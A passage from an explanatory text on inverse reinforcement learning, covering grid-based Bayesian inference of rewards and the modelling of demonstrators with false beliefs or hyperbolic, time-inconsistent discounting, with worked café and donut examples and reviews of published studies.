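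More data make this problem worse because the peak gets narrower. Suppose the man picks B on 800 visits out of 1,000, and the observer uses the wider café grid, with u from −1 to 6. The point (u = 3, β = 0.5) now gets more than 99.99% of the posterior because its product, 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, is the nearest on the grid to the βu of about 1.39 estimated from the data. In this model, the data can determine only that product, so the extra visits can't separate taste from carelessness, even though the posterior makes it look as if they have.

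The observer can check the grid by halving the spacing and seeing whether the answer changes. With u in steps of 0.5, the near-certainty disappears, and the probability splits into 38% for u = 1.5, 23% for u = 2.5 and 38% for u = 3. The observer should also compare the best grid point's predictions with the data, because normalising makes the probabilities add up to 1 even if every point fits badly. On the original 12-point grid, the two best points predict that he picks B 73% of the time, but he picked it on 80% of 1,000 visits. Random variation would almost never produce such a large gap over that many visits.

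### Priors that only look uniform

Giving every grid point the same probability makes an assumption about β that depends on the grid's spacing. The values 0.5, 1 and 2 go up by doubling, so equal probabilities amount to a uniform prior on log β. Other observers might choose a uniform prior on β or, following the economists, on the noise scale σ = 1/β. If β lies between 0.5 and 2, the prior probability that it is below 1 is one third when β is uniform, one half when log β is uniform, and two thirds when σ is uniform.

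A grid can represent any of these priors if the observer treats each point as the centre of a cell and weights it by the cell's size. Gen's *Debugging Models with Enumerative Inference*, a tutorial for a programming language that automates such calculations, does this by adding the logarithm of each cell's volume to its score. For β = 0.5, 1 and 2, the cell widths are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 when measured in β and 4 : 2 : 1 when measured in σ. Applying these weights to the original ten visits gives:

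| Uniform prior on | Probability that u = 1 | Probability that u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| log β | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| σ = 1/β | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The most probable value of u changes from 1 to 2, although every row uses the same data and likelihood. Rerunning the grid with the parameter expressed in another reasonable way is therefore a useful check. If the conclusion changes, it came partly from the prior, and the observer has to justify that prior or report how much the conclusion depends on it. In this example, the man probably prefers B under all three priors.

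### What a grid costs

A grid with ten values for each of five parameters has 100,000 points. The parameters might be the rewards of two cafés, β, how steeply the demonstrator discounts delayed rewards, and how likely she thinks it is that one café is open. If no two points can share a solution, the observer has to solve 100,000 planning problems, and a sixth parameter with ten values would raise that to a million.

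The running time depends on the size of each problem and on γ. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one sweep of value iteration is roughly the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 40,000 for 100 states and 4 actions. Each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of γ, so cutting it to a thousandth takes 31 sweeps at γ = 0.8 but 688 at γ = 0.99. At a billion operations a second, all 100,000 problems would take about two minutes at γ = 0.8 and 46 minutes at γ = 0.99.

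With 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, computing the same grid would take more than ten months. Policy iteration, which alternates between calculating a policy's value and improving the policy, needs only a few rounds, but the time per round grows with the cube of the number of states. In practice, both methods are often much faster than this because most actions lead to only a few possible next states.

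Faster computers don't help much when there are many parameters. *BDA lecture 4* considers ten parameters with 50 values each, or about 10¹⁷ grid points. A laptop that evaluates 50 million simple probability densities a second would need about 60 years. An IRL grid takes more work per point, because it requires solving a planning problem rather than evaluating a single formula. *The Grid sampler*, from the cosmological model-fitting package CosmoSIS, puts the practical limit at about four parameters.

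### When a grid is the best choice

Below that limit, a grid has advantages. The calculation at each point is independent, so the observer can spread the work over as many processors as are available. CosmoSIS also recommends grids in low dimensions because they give smoother and more exact results than random sampling. Small grids have been enough for some influential IRL experiments. Evans and colleagues used one for their ignorant and inconsistent agents, and Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used one with 25 reward functions.

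A grid is especially useful when several separate explanations fit the data. For the woman who walked past the open café five times, lunch there was about equally likely to be worth 5 or 10. The average is 7.5, which neither explanation supports. A search for the single best answer would find only one of them, while the joint posterior shows both, along with the link between the higher value and a mistaken belief that the café is shut.

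The observer can also look at only the grid points that match one explanation, to see what follows if that explanation is right. Gen's tutorial fits a straight line to five data points, any of which may be a stray measurement. The posterior on its 12,288-point grid has two peaks because either of two measurements could be the stray one. Keeping only the grid points that treat one particular measurement as stray leaves a single peak, close to the true line.

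Even when a grid is too slow for routine use, it can show whether a strange answer comes from the model or from a faster method of calculation. In another of the tutorial's examples, the true line has a slope of 2.8, but two sampling methods estimate average slopes of 0.68 and 0.61. A fine grid also gives the true slope very little probability, so the fault was in the model, not the sampling methods. The model's prior made steep lines very unlikely and stray measurements too common. The tutorial then treats those assumptions as unknowns too, checks the new model on a coarse grid of 256,000 points, and switches to sampling for finer detail.

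## Allowing for a demonstrator with wrong beliefs about the environment

A finer grid can't help an observer whose behavioural model doesn't allow for false beliefs. Sometimes a person doesn't know the current state, such as whether a café is open today. At other times they know the state but misunderstand what their actions do, like a hotel guest who turns the shower lever left for hot water and gets cold. Looking through the café window corrects a mistake about whether it's open, though the answer may be different tomorrow. The mistake about the lever affects every shower until the guest learns how it works.

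An observer can sometimes describe a false belief about the state as a wrong transition model. The woman who thinks the café is shut, for example, expects that turning in will lead to the canteen. This description works as long as her belief stays the same. If she may look through the window on the way, the observer needs a model of how her belief changes.

### Two transition models in one likelihood

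The demonstrator plans with her subjective model, written T̂. Her Q-values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation with T̂ in place of the true model T:

Q̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q̂(s′, a′)

What happens after she acts depends on the true model. The probability of a whole record of states and actions is

P(record | R, T̂) = P(s₀) Π π(a | s; R, T̂) T(s′ | s, a)

where π is the Boltzmann rule applied to Q̂, and the product runs over all the steps. If the observer knows T, the factors T(s′ | s, a) are the same for every candidate explanation and cancel when the observer normalises the posterior. Only the policy changes. In the grid algorithm, T̂ is one of the "other unknowns" that go into the planning step.

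To predict where the demonstrator will end up, the observer runs her policy through the true model, T. To help her, an assistant should combine her rewards with T, since she presumably wants what is best in the real world, not in the one she imagines.

### Five lunches at café A

A student eats at café A five days in a row. Lunch at A is worth 1 to him. Lunch at B is worth R(B), which is 0, 1 or 3 with equal prior probability. β is 2. If B is shut, he gets nothing, so he values going there at b × R(B), where b is the probability he assigns to B being open.

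Suppose the observer assumes the demonstrator knows that B is open, so b = 1. If R(B) were 3, the demonstrator would pick A on only 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 1.8%, of days, and the probability of picking A five times in a row would be about 2 in a billion. The probability of the same five choices is 53% if R(B) = 0 and 3% if R(B) = 1. After normalising, R(B) = 3 has a posterior probability of about 3 in a billion.

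Now suppose b may be 1 or 0.1, with equal prior probability. If R(B) = 3 and b = 0.1, going to B is worth only 0.3 to him. He then picks A on 80% of days, and five in a row have a probability of 33%. Rounded to two places, the posterior is:

| | b = 1 | b = 0.1 | Total for R(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(B) = 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| R(B) = 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| R(B) = 3 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
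| Total for b | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

The probability that he would much prefer B has risen from 3 in a billion to about 0.18. If telling him that B is open led him to the better café, he would gain 2 per lunch with probability 0.18, or about 0.35 on average, so a quick mention is now probably worth the interruption.

The result depends on the prior for b, but it depends more on how strongly the demonstrator doubts that B is open. If the observer gives b = 0.1 a prior probability of only 1%, the posterior probability of R(B) = 3 is still 0.6%, more than a million times higher than before. If the alternative to b = 1 is 0.5 instead of 0.1, with equal prior probability, the posterior probability of R(B) = 3 is only 0.1%. When B is worth three times as much as A, anyone who thinks B has more than a one-in-three chance of being open should try it, so mild doubt can't explain why the demonstrator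 stays away.

Observing more lunches at A helps only slowly. After twenty in a row, R(B) = 3 still has a probability of 6%. The student also never goes to B, so he has no chance to correct his belief. In this example only the product b × R(B) affects his choices, so we may not be able to tell what he believes apart from what he wants from his behaviour alone.

### Belief states

People also look around and change their minds. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the demonstrator can't see the state directly. She has a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and she updates it by Bayes' rule after each action a and observation o:

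b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum carries her old belief forward through the transition model. O is the probability of making that observation in the new state, so it shifts the belief towards states that fit what she saw. If her transition model is wrong as well, T̂ replaces T here too.

Suppose the student sees lights in B's window on the sixth day. The lights are on 90% of the time when B is open and 10% of the time when it is shut, so the probability he assigns to B being open rises from 0.1 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. If R(B) = 3, his chance of going to B rises from 20% to 73%. If R(B) = 0, it stays at 12%. A visit to B on that day is therefore about six times as probable if he loves the place as if he gets nothing from it. But the observer has to know or infer that he saw the lights.

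In a POMDP, the Q-values depend on the belief state, so an action can be worthwhile for what it reveals. Suppose the student walks past A, looks round the corner, finds B shut and comes back to eat at A. An observer who assumes he knew B was shut would think the walk pointless. If he was unsure, the walk makes sense when b × (R(B) − 1) is greater than the effort it takes. The detour is evidence that he prefers B and thought it might be open, even though he ended up at A.

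Cognitive scientists developed models of this kind to explain how people interpret one another's behaviour. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) models how people jointly attribute beliefs and desires. According to *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), the 2011 paper found that people interpret inefficient actions as rational planning from a mistaken understanding rather than as random errors. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) adds percepts, so its model infers from a person's movements what they want, believe and have seen.

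*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes out the joint posterior over a goal g and a history of beliefs:

P(g, beliefs | actions) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) Π P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

The sum is over possible histories of the world's state, because the observer may not know the true history either. Each action depends on the belief the person had just before it, and the next state depends on the previous state and the action. P(bₜ | sₜ) describes how the person's belief depends on the state of the world.

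The paper then simplifies this by assuming that the demonstrator knows the environment perfectly, so bₜ equals sₜ. The observer repeats the grid calculation, with a grid point for every combination of goal and starting state, but here can learn about the world from the demonstrator. For example, if a regular who knows the opening hours walks straight to B, B is probably open.

### Inferring beliefs from what someone could have seen

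An observer can also estimate beliefs without looking at choices. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, had a robot follow a person around a simulated house and infer where the person thought each object was. In their scenario, "Parents are Out!", the person leaves a tidy home, someone moves most of the objects, and the person returns and walks through the rooms for about a minute.

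The robot keeps two maps, one for its own belief about where things are and one for the person's. Whenever it sees the person, it uses their shoulders and hips to estimate which way they are facing. It guesses the route they took since the last sighting, works out which objects they would have had in view, and copies the new positions of those objects from its own map to theirs. Objects that the person hasn't passed stay on their map where they were before the party.

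The robot estimated where the person thought each object was, with an average error of 0.36 metres. Replacing its camera-based detection with perfect information from the simulator did not reduce the error. Even when nothing in the house had moved, the error was just under 0.25 metres, and the researchers attributed this to the simulator. They then used the inferred beliefs to decide what to tell the person before an activity such as cooking. With the most precise method, 77% of the objects the robot picked out were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects.

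These numbers probably overstate how accurate the system would be with real people, who overlook things and forget them. The "person" was a simulated agent that noticed everything in view and updated its memory by the same procedure the robot assumed. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a physical robot, but they measured its accuracy only in simulation.

This approach is attractive for IRL because the evidence about beliefs doesn't depend on the reward function. If a robot sees the student glance at B's lit window, it can raise b before considering where he eats. The robot can't see a misunderstanding of how things work in the same way, so it has to infer one from his actions.

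### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the general problem with three unknowns: the reward function, the demonstrator's belief about the transition model, and the true transition model. They assume that each has a set of adjustable parameters, and search for the values that maximise

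Σ [log π(a | s; R, T̂) + log T(s′ | s, a)]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood above, without the starting state. The rewards and T̂ affect only the first term, and T affects only the second.

The search works by small steps in the direction that improves the fit. With soft Q-values and β = 1, the effect of a parameter θ on the log-probability of an action is

∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂θ − Σ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′) / ∂θ

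For the reward weights, this works much as in maximum causal entropy IRL, except that the demonstrator's own model determines the feature totals she expects. If θ is part of T̂, the derivative measures how much better the action would look to her if she thought some outcome more likely. The observer can thus explain a surprising action by inferring either that she likes where it leads or that she wrongly thinks it leads somewhere she likes.

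The algorithm starts with a simple estimate of the dynamics from the recorded transitions, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-values and the policy for the current parameters.
2. Compute the derivatives of the Q-values by another iterative calculation, which Herman and colleagues prove converges to a single answer.
3. Change the parameters slightly and start again.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated traveller crossing a landscape taken from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in the forest, so the traveller had to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer, safer paths. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than other methods to predict the traveller's behaviour well, and it also did better after the researchers transferred the learned rewards and dynamics to a second landscape. An observer can learn about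 the dynamics from the traveller's choices. If the traveller keeps going round the forest, the observer has reason to think that it is hard to cross, even if nobody has recorded a crossing.

However, the researchers assumed in these experiments that the traveller knew the true dynamics, so T̂ and T were the same. This assumption allowed the traveller's choices to improve the estimate of T. The experiments do not test whether the method can recover a false belief.

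### Learning the belief first

A demonstrator's reward and their subjective model can each explain the same action, so it helps to fix one of them. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch people do tasks whose rewards are known and fit the subjective model to their mistakes, then use that model to infer what the same people want in new tasks. This approach also suits tennis players, because we can presume they want to win the point. It requires the subjective model to stay the same throughout, which Reddy and colleagues consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it unintuitive.

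An ordinary method for learning dynamics would fit T̂ to the recorded next states, but those show what really happened and not what the person expected. Reddy and colleagues instead look for a T̂ and a set of soft Q-values that make the observed actions probable and also agree with each other. The disagreement at a state and action is the soft Bellman error:

δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

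The reward R is known and may depend on the next state, and V is the soft value. The method minimises

−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

where the first sum covers the recorded actions in all the tasks and the second covers states and actions whether or not anyone visited them. The constant ρ sets how heavily the method penalises disagreement. This avoids solving the planning problem again for every candidate T̂, so it also works when the states are continuous, like positions and speeds.

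A single task isn't enough, even with known rewards. If someone is trying to reach one particular square, a T̂ in which every action leads straight to that square can explain whatever they do. Using many targets rules this out, since no single model can send the same action to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the mistakes to confusion between actions:

T̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, c) f(c | s, a)

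Here f(c | s, a) is the probability that a person who presses a in state s expects the effect of c. In this model, a person can mistake left for down but can't expect to jump across the map.

In a simulation on a 7 × 7 grid, they scrambled a user's buttons and recorded 1,000 demonstrations for each target. The estimate of T̂ improved with more targets. The restriction helped when the scrambling was the same on every square but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied. In another simulation, the user steered a moving point as if inertia didn't exist, and the method recovered that belief.

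Reddy and colleagues then inferred rewards from a user with scrambled buttons. Standard IRL failed with the true dynamics but recovered accurate rewards with T̂, the model of the user's beliefs about the dynamics learned from the known tasks. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

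### Twelve people and a lunar lander

To test whether real people make such mistakes, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 participants to play *Lunar Lander*, a game where players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags had nine possible positions, giving nine tasks with known rewards. Each participant played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants.

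The researchers represented T̂ as a mixture of 100 random settings of the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. The players often crashed without help, and their actions made the most sense in a slower version of the game, where forces are smaller and the craft falls more slowly.

The assistance replaced each of the player's actions with one that had the effect the player seemed to expect. When the player chose action a, the computer used T̂ to predict the state the player expected next, then took the action whose real outcome was closest to that state. The computer didn't need to know where the player wanted to land. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

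This is good evidence that the fitted model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. Someone who understands the physics but reacts too slowly may also behave as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too demanding. The same help with the controls can be justified in all these cases, but telling players about gravity might help only those who misunderstand it. The study with human players also used known rewards throughout, so inference of unknown rewards was tested only in the simulation with scrambled buttons.

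### When people rate what a robot does

False beliefs affect judgements as well as actions. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know that it gets stuck gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty, and a program that takes the rating at face value misjudges what the owner wants.

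Gong and Zhang infer the reward function and the person's belief about the robot from such ratings. They assume that the person imagines how the robot ought to behave, given their rewards R and their subjective model T̂, and compares this with what it does. For a robot that takes n actions, the expected rating is

rating = highest possible rating × [Π π(a | s; R, T̂)]^(1/n)

The bracket gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the person's imagined policy assigns to the robot's actions. This prevents a long demonstration from getting a low rating merely because it contains many actions. Actual ratings are normally distributed around the expected rating. The posterior covers the reward weights and the transition probabilities for every state and action. That is far too many unknowns to evaluate on a grid, so Gong and Zhang approximate the posterior.

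In a simulated 7 × 7 world, Gong and Zhang modeled a rater who believed that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed. Such a rater may want the robot to go up but give high ratings when it moves down, because they expect "down" to take it up. Methods that assumed correct beliefs learned preferences opposite to the true ones. Gong and Zhang's method learned rewards at a distance of 12.2 from the true ones, compared with 26.7 for a version that kept the dynamics fixed at the truth and 16.4 for a variant of Herman and colleagues' method adapted to ratings.

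They also ran an online study about a robot that fetches coffee and can use an umbrella when it rains. Half the participants saw a humanoid robot and half a wheeled one, with 12 valid responses left in each group after exclusions. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill coffee while holding the umbrella, but participants expected the reverse. Before seeing any demonstrations, participants rated the humanoid's risk of spilling at 3.58 on a five-point scale and the wheeled robot's at 2.92. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet, at 3.67 against 2.83. From ratings of seven demonstrations, Gong and Zhang's method recovered this difference in concern, while the version that assumed correct beliefs found the opposite. The study illustrates the danger of assuming correct beliefs, but it can't measure the size of that danger well, because each group had only 12 people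 and both questionnaire differences were fairly close to the threshold of statistical significance.

Shaheen and colleagues tested the underlying assumption in a randomised trial with 211 participants, who helped an elf plan a route to a cookie past dangerous holes. Everyone had the same goal, but some were told the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. Participants rated the risk of slipping, then gave three kinds of feedback on planned routes: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn by watching whether the description of the ground was true.

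The instructions changed the risk ratings, and the ratings predicted the feedback. Through the change in ratings alone, telling people that the ground was stable moved their feedback towards the routes best suited to stable ground by 0.59 standard deviations when the map showed grass and 0.33 when it showed ice. The researchers found no evidence that this effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections is unlikely to remove the problem. The instructions also moved the feedback by 0.48 standard deviations for grass and 0.66 for ice in ways that the risk ratings didn't account for. Some participants may have drawn the route they thought the researchers expected, although the instructions described the ground and didn't recommend a route.

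### A prior on how accurate the demonstrator's model is

An observer who lets T̂ be anything can explain almost any behaviour, while one who sets T̂ equal to T can't explain mistaken behaviour at all. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a dial between the two. Their prior is

P(R, T̂) ∝ exp(λ Σ log T̂(s′ | s, a))

where the sum is over the transitions in the recorded demonstrations. A T̂ that makes those transitions probable gets a higher prior, and λ says how much this matters. At λ = 0 the demonstrator may believe anything, and at a large λ she must have expected roughly what happened. It is an unusual prior because it depends on the data, but it expresses a natural idea: experts usually know what their actions will do.

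Wei and colleagues found that a large λ also makes the learned policy robust, meaning that it performs well in the real environment even when the recordings cover little of it. With soft Q-values and β = 1, the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If T̂ is accurate along the recorded paths, adding these up with discounting makes the intermediate values cancel on average, which leaves

log-likelihood ≈ reward collected in the demonstrations − V(s₀)

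V(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state, roughly the highest total reward anyone could expect from there if T̂ were true. To make the likelihood large, the fit has to keep V(s₀) low, either by lowering rewards away from the demonstrated paths or by making T̂ predict worse outcomes there. The prior prevents T̂ from becoming too pessimistic only for transitions that appear in the data.

Suppose an expert courier never uses a certain alley. He would have taken it if he had thought it was a good short cut, so the fit tends towards a T̂ in which the alley is slow or blocked. A robot that plans with this T̂ will avoid the alley too. Without this pessimism, a small error in the estimated dynamics could make an unexplored alley look like a good route, and the robot would take it. Other methods that learn only from recordings prevent this with a specially designed penalty on unfamiliar states.

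A weak prior has the opposite effect along the demonstrated paths. In a 5 × 5 grid where diagonal moves were impossible, fitting with λ = 0.001 produced a T̂ that included many diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. That fit assigned only 21% of its estimated goal probability to the true goal, compared with 43% at λ = 0.5 and 41% at λ = 10. Wei and colleagues say that the lowest λ corresponds roughly to Herman and colleagues' method, which has no such prior. In nine tests with simulated walking and running robots, each using ten expert recordings, Wei and colleagues' two algorithms beat the alternatives in six and came very close to the best in two more.

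They also proved a limit on how much worse than the expert the learned policy can be. The part of the limit from errors in the policy grows with 1 / (1 − γ), while the part from errors in T̂ grows with 1 / (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 these factors are 100 and 10,000, so in long tasks an inaccurate transition model can make the learned policy much worse than the expert.

The discussion so far concerns competent demonstrators. When demonstrators are mistaken, a large λ rules out only some false beliefs. The lunar lander players' misjudgements led to crashes that are in the recordings, so a large λ would force the inference that they expected to crash. The student who always eats at A leaves no record of what happens when he tries B, so even a very large λ is consistent with him believing that B is shut. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future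 work.

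## Allowing for plans that change over time

People whose beliefs are accurate may still make a plan and then abandon it. Someone may choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but also choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. If she can choose again on the thirtieth day, she will take the $100.

Hyperbolic discounting predicts this reversal. It multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the value falls. With delays in days and k = 1, which is unrealistically steep for money but keeps the arithmetic easy, the values are:

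| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 |
|---|---|---|
| Now or tomorrow | 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
| In 30 or 31 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |

Waiting one day halves the value of an immediate reward but takes only about 3% off a reward that is a month away.

The discount factor γ in a standard MDP can't produce a reversal. Each day of delay multiplies the value by the same γ, so she prefers the $110 if γ is above 0.91, whatever the date. This is exponential discounting, the only kind that never leads to reversals. Skalse and Abate (2024) restate this result from the 1950s in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They point out that most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, although behavioural research suggests that the hyperbolic curve describes people better.

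### Naive and sophisticated planners

To plan several steps ahead, a person also has to predict her own later choices. A naive planner assumes that she will go on weighing the options as she does now. A sophisticated planner knows that a reward will tempt her more when it is close. Evans and colleagues describe both with one pair of formulas:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) Σ P(a′ | s′, d′) EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

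EU(s, a, d) is the expected utility of taking action a in state s, judged from d steps beforehand. The outer sum covers the possible next states and the inner sum covers the actions she might take there. She predicts her future self's choice using the delay d′, which is d + 1 for a naive planner and 0 for a sophisticated planner. Both value future rewards from the present, so the last term has d + 1 in either case. To predict what someone actually does, the observer sets d to 0.

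Suppose a woman with k = 1 per step is walking to lunch. A donut, worth 6 to her, is three steps away. A café lunch, worth 12, is five steps away if she walks past the donut shop, or six steps by a detour that avoids it. On the short route, the values change as she walks:

| Position | Donut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6/4 = 1.5 | 12/6 = 2.0 |
| One step on | 6/3 = 2.0 | 12/5 = 2.4 |
| Two steps on | 6/2 = 3.0 | 12/4 = 3.0 |
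| Shop door | 6/1 = 6.0 | 12/3 = 4.0 |

If she is naive, she sets out for the café by the short route, because she values it at 2.0 and the detour at 12/7, or about 1.71. When she imagines her choice at the shop door, she uses d′ = 3, which gives the values in the first row. When she gets there, the values are those in the last row, so she eats the donut.

If she is sophisticated, she imagines the same choice with d′ = 0 and predicts that she will give in. Because the short route ends in a donut, it is worth only 1.5 to her, so she takes the detour. She has no more willpower than the naive walker and would also give in at the door.

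These figures assume she makes no random errors. At β = 1, the naive walker expects to get past the shop 62% of the time but actually does so 12% of the time. The sophisticated walker predicts 12%.

Ordinary value iteration can't solve the sophisticated planner's problem, because the self who plans today and the self who acts tomorrow rank the options differently. Economists treat the problem as a game between a person's selves at different times. They solve it by working backwards from the last period, which gives a single answer except when options tie, as *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains.

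Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute planner, who keeps to her first plan even when her preferences change. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person joins but never exercises, a sophisticated person doesn't join, and a resolute person joins and exercises. All three have the same rewards, so an observer who ignores the planning type could wrongly conclude that the person who never joined doesn't care about fitness.

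### Working back from the route to the reward

An observer who sees the woman take the detour can bound how much she values the café. Suppose the observer knows that a donut is worth 6 to her and that k = 1, and ignores random error. The café must be worth more than 10.5, or the detour wouldn't be better than a donut. It must also be worth less than 18, or she would trust herself to walk past the shop. A planner who discounts exponentially would always take the shorter route to the café.

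If the observer doesn't know k, the limits on the two unknowns depend on each other:

| Reward for café lunch | Values of k that explain the detour |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | none |
| 9 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 12 | above 0.5 |
| 24 | above 1.5 |

If she loves the café, only steep discounting can explain why she expects to give in to the donuts when she is near them. One detour therefore shows that she prefers the café, but not by how much.

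The naive walker is harder to interpret because she walks straight to the donut shop and eats there, as someone who preferred donuts would. Evans and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by putting a second branch of the donut chain nearer the start, where someone who only wanted a donut, and knew about that branch, would have stopped.

### Inferring tastes, beliefs and temptation together

Their map has two identical donut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a place with a large immediate reward can be especially tempting from nearby. One simulated walker, Alice, passes the nearer donut shop, heads for the vegetarian café, and turns into the second donut shop on the way. Another, Beth, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second donut shop.

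The observer's task is to infer five things about each walker:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Here p(s) is her belief about the state of the world, such as which places are open, and U is her utility function, which corresponds to R. Y is her type, which can be a non-discounter, a naive discounter or a sophisticated discounter. k is the discount strength, and α is the noise parameter, which is the same as β. Each has an independent uniform prior over a limited range.

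Evans and colleagues wrote the model in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. One function chooses an action by calling a second, which computes expected utility and calls the first to predict later actions. The program enumerates every combination on a discrete grid and uses dynamic programming to avoid solving the same subproblem twice. A researcher can add another bias by changing these functions, without changing the inference method.

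For Alice's walk, the posterior favours two explanations, that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut.

If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may also have taken the longer route because she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and went on to the café. The posterior links her tastes to her belief about whether the shop was open. If she was confident that it was open, a high reward for noodles makes her route more probable. If she thought it was closed, the route is equally probable whatever noodles are worth to her, so the observer learns nothing about how much she likes them.

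### Human judges and the same walks

Evans and colleagues checked whether these inferences were sensible by asking people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood and saw two earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the vegetarian café. One group then saw Alice's walk and the other saw Beth's, and each group rated four explanations from 1 to 3. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

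This experiment favored temptation as an explanation, because the judges already had evidence of the walker's tastes and knew that her beliefs were correct. The second experiment gave judges neither piece of information and asked them to explain the walks in their own words, with 31 judges for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other, then compared how common each was with the model's rating of how well it explained the walk.

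People and the model agreed on the three leading explanations for each route, and both rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. Many people thought that Alice either didn't know about the nearer donut shop or preferred the second one. Evans and colleagues explain that temptation predicts these routes only when the rewards fall within a narrow range, as in the example with the detour. An observer who sees a single walk should therefore be slow to conclude that the walker was tempted.

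### Two donuts and one café lunch

The third experiment used three trips by the same walker. She ate donuts on two of them, one with a closed road that limited her routes, and went to the vegetarian café on the other, which was Beth's long walk. Counting visits suggests that she prefers donuts, and the model gave the same result when it left out time inconsistency. When it included time inconsistency, it gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

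A simplified version shows how a person can prefer the option she chooses less often. Suppose the woman from the earlier example takes the detour to the café one day and stops for a donut on two other days, when the detour is closed. The table compares four equally probable explanations at β = 1. In the three without discounting, walking carries no penalty.

| Explanation | Takes detour when open | Eats donut when it is closed | Probability of all three trips | Posterior |
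|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café 12, donut 6, sophisticated, k = 1 | 54% | 88% | 41.8% | 66% |
| Café 7, donut 6, no discounting | 57% | 27% | 4.1% | 6% |
| Café 6, donut 7, no discounting | 32% | 73% | 17.4% | 27% |
| Café 6, donut 12, no discounting | 0.3% | 99.8% | 0.3% | under 1% |

The probability that she prefers the café is 72%. An observer who leaves out the first row would be 81% sure that she prefers donuts.

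The main alternative explanation is that she mildly likes donuts and chooses carelessly. At β = 3, carelessness explains her choices much less well, and the probability that she prefers the café rises to 93%. Evans and colleagues likewise found that their figure rose above 0.59 when they made high noise less probable in the prior.

Of the 50 people who judged the three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points. But if each person gave one answer, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95% interval is roughly 40% to 68%. The result is consistent with an even split.

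The closeness of 54% and 0.59 is also less impressive than it looks, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If all 50 judges had been 59% confident that the café was preferred, and each had named the likelier preference, all of them would have chosen the café.

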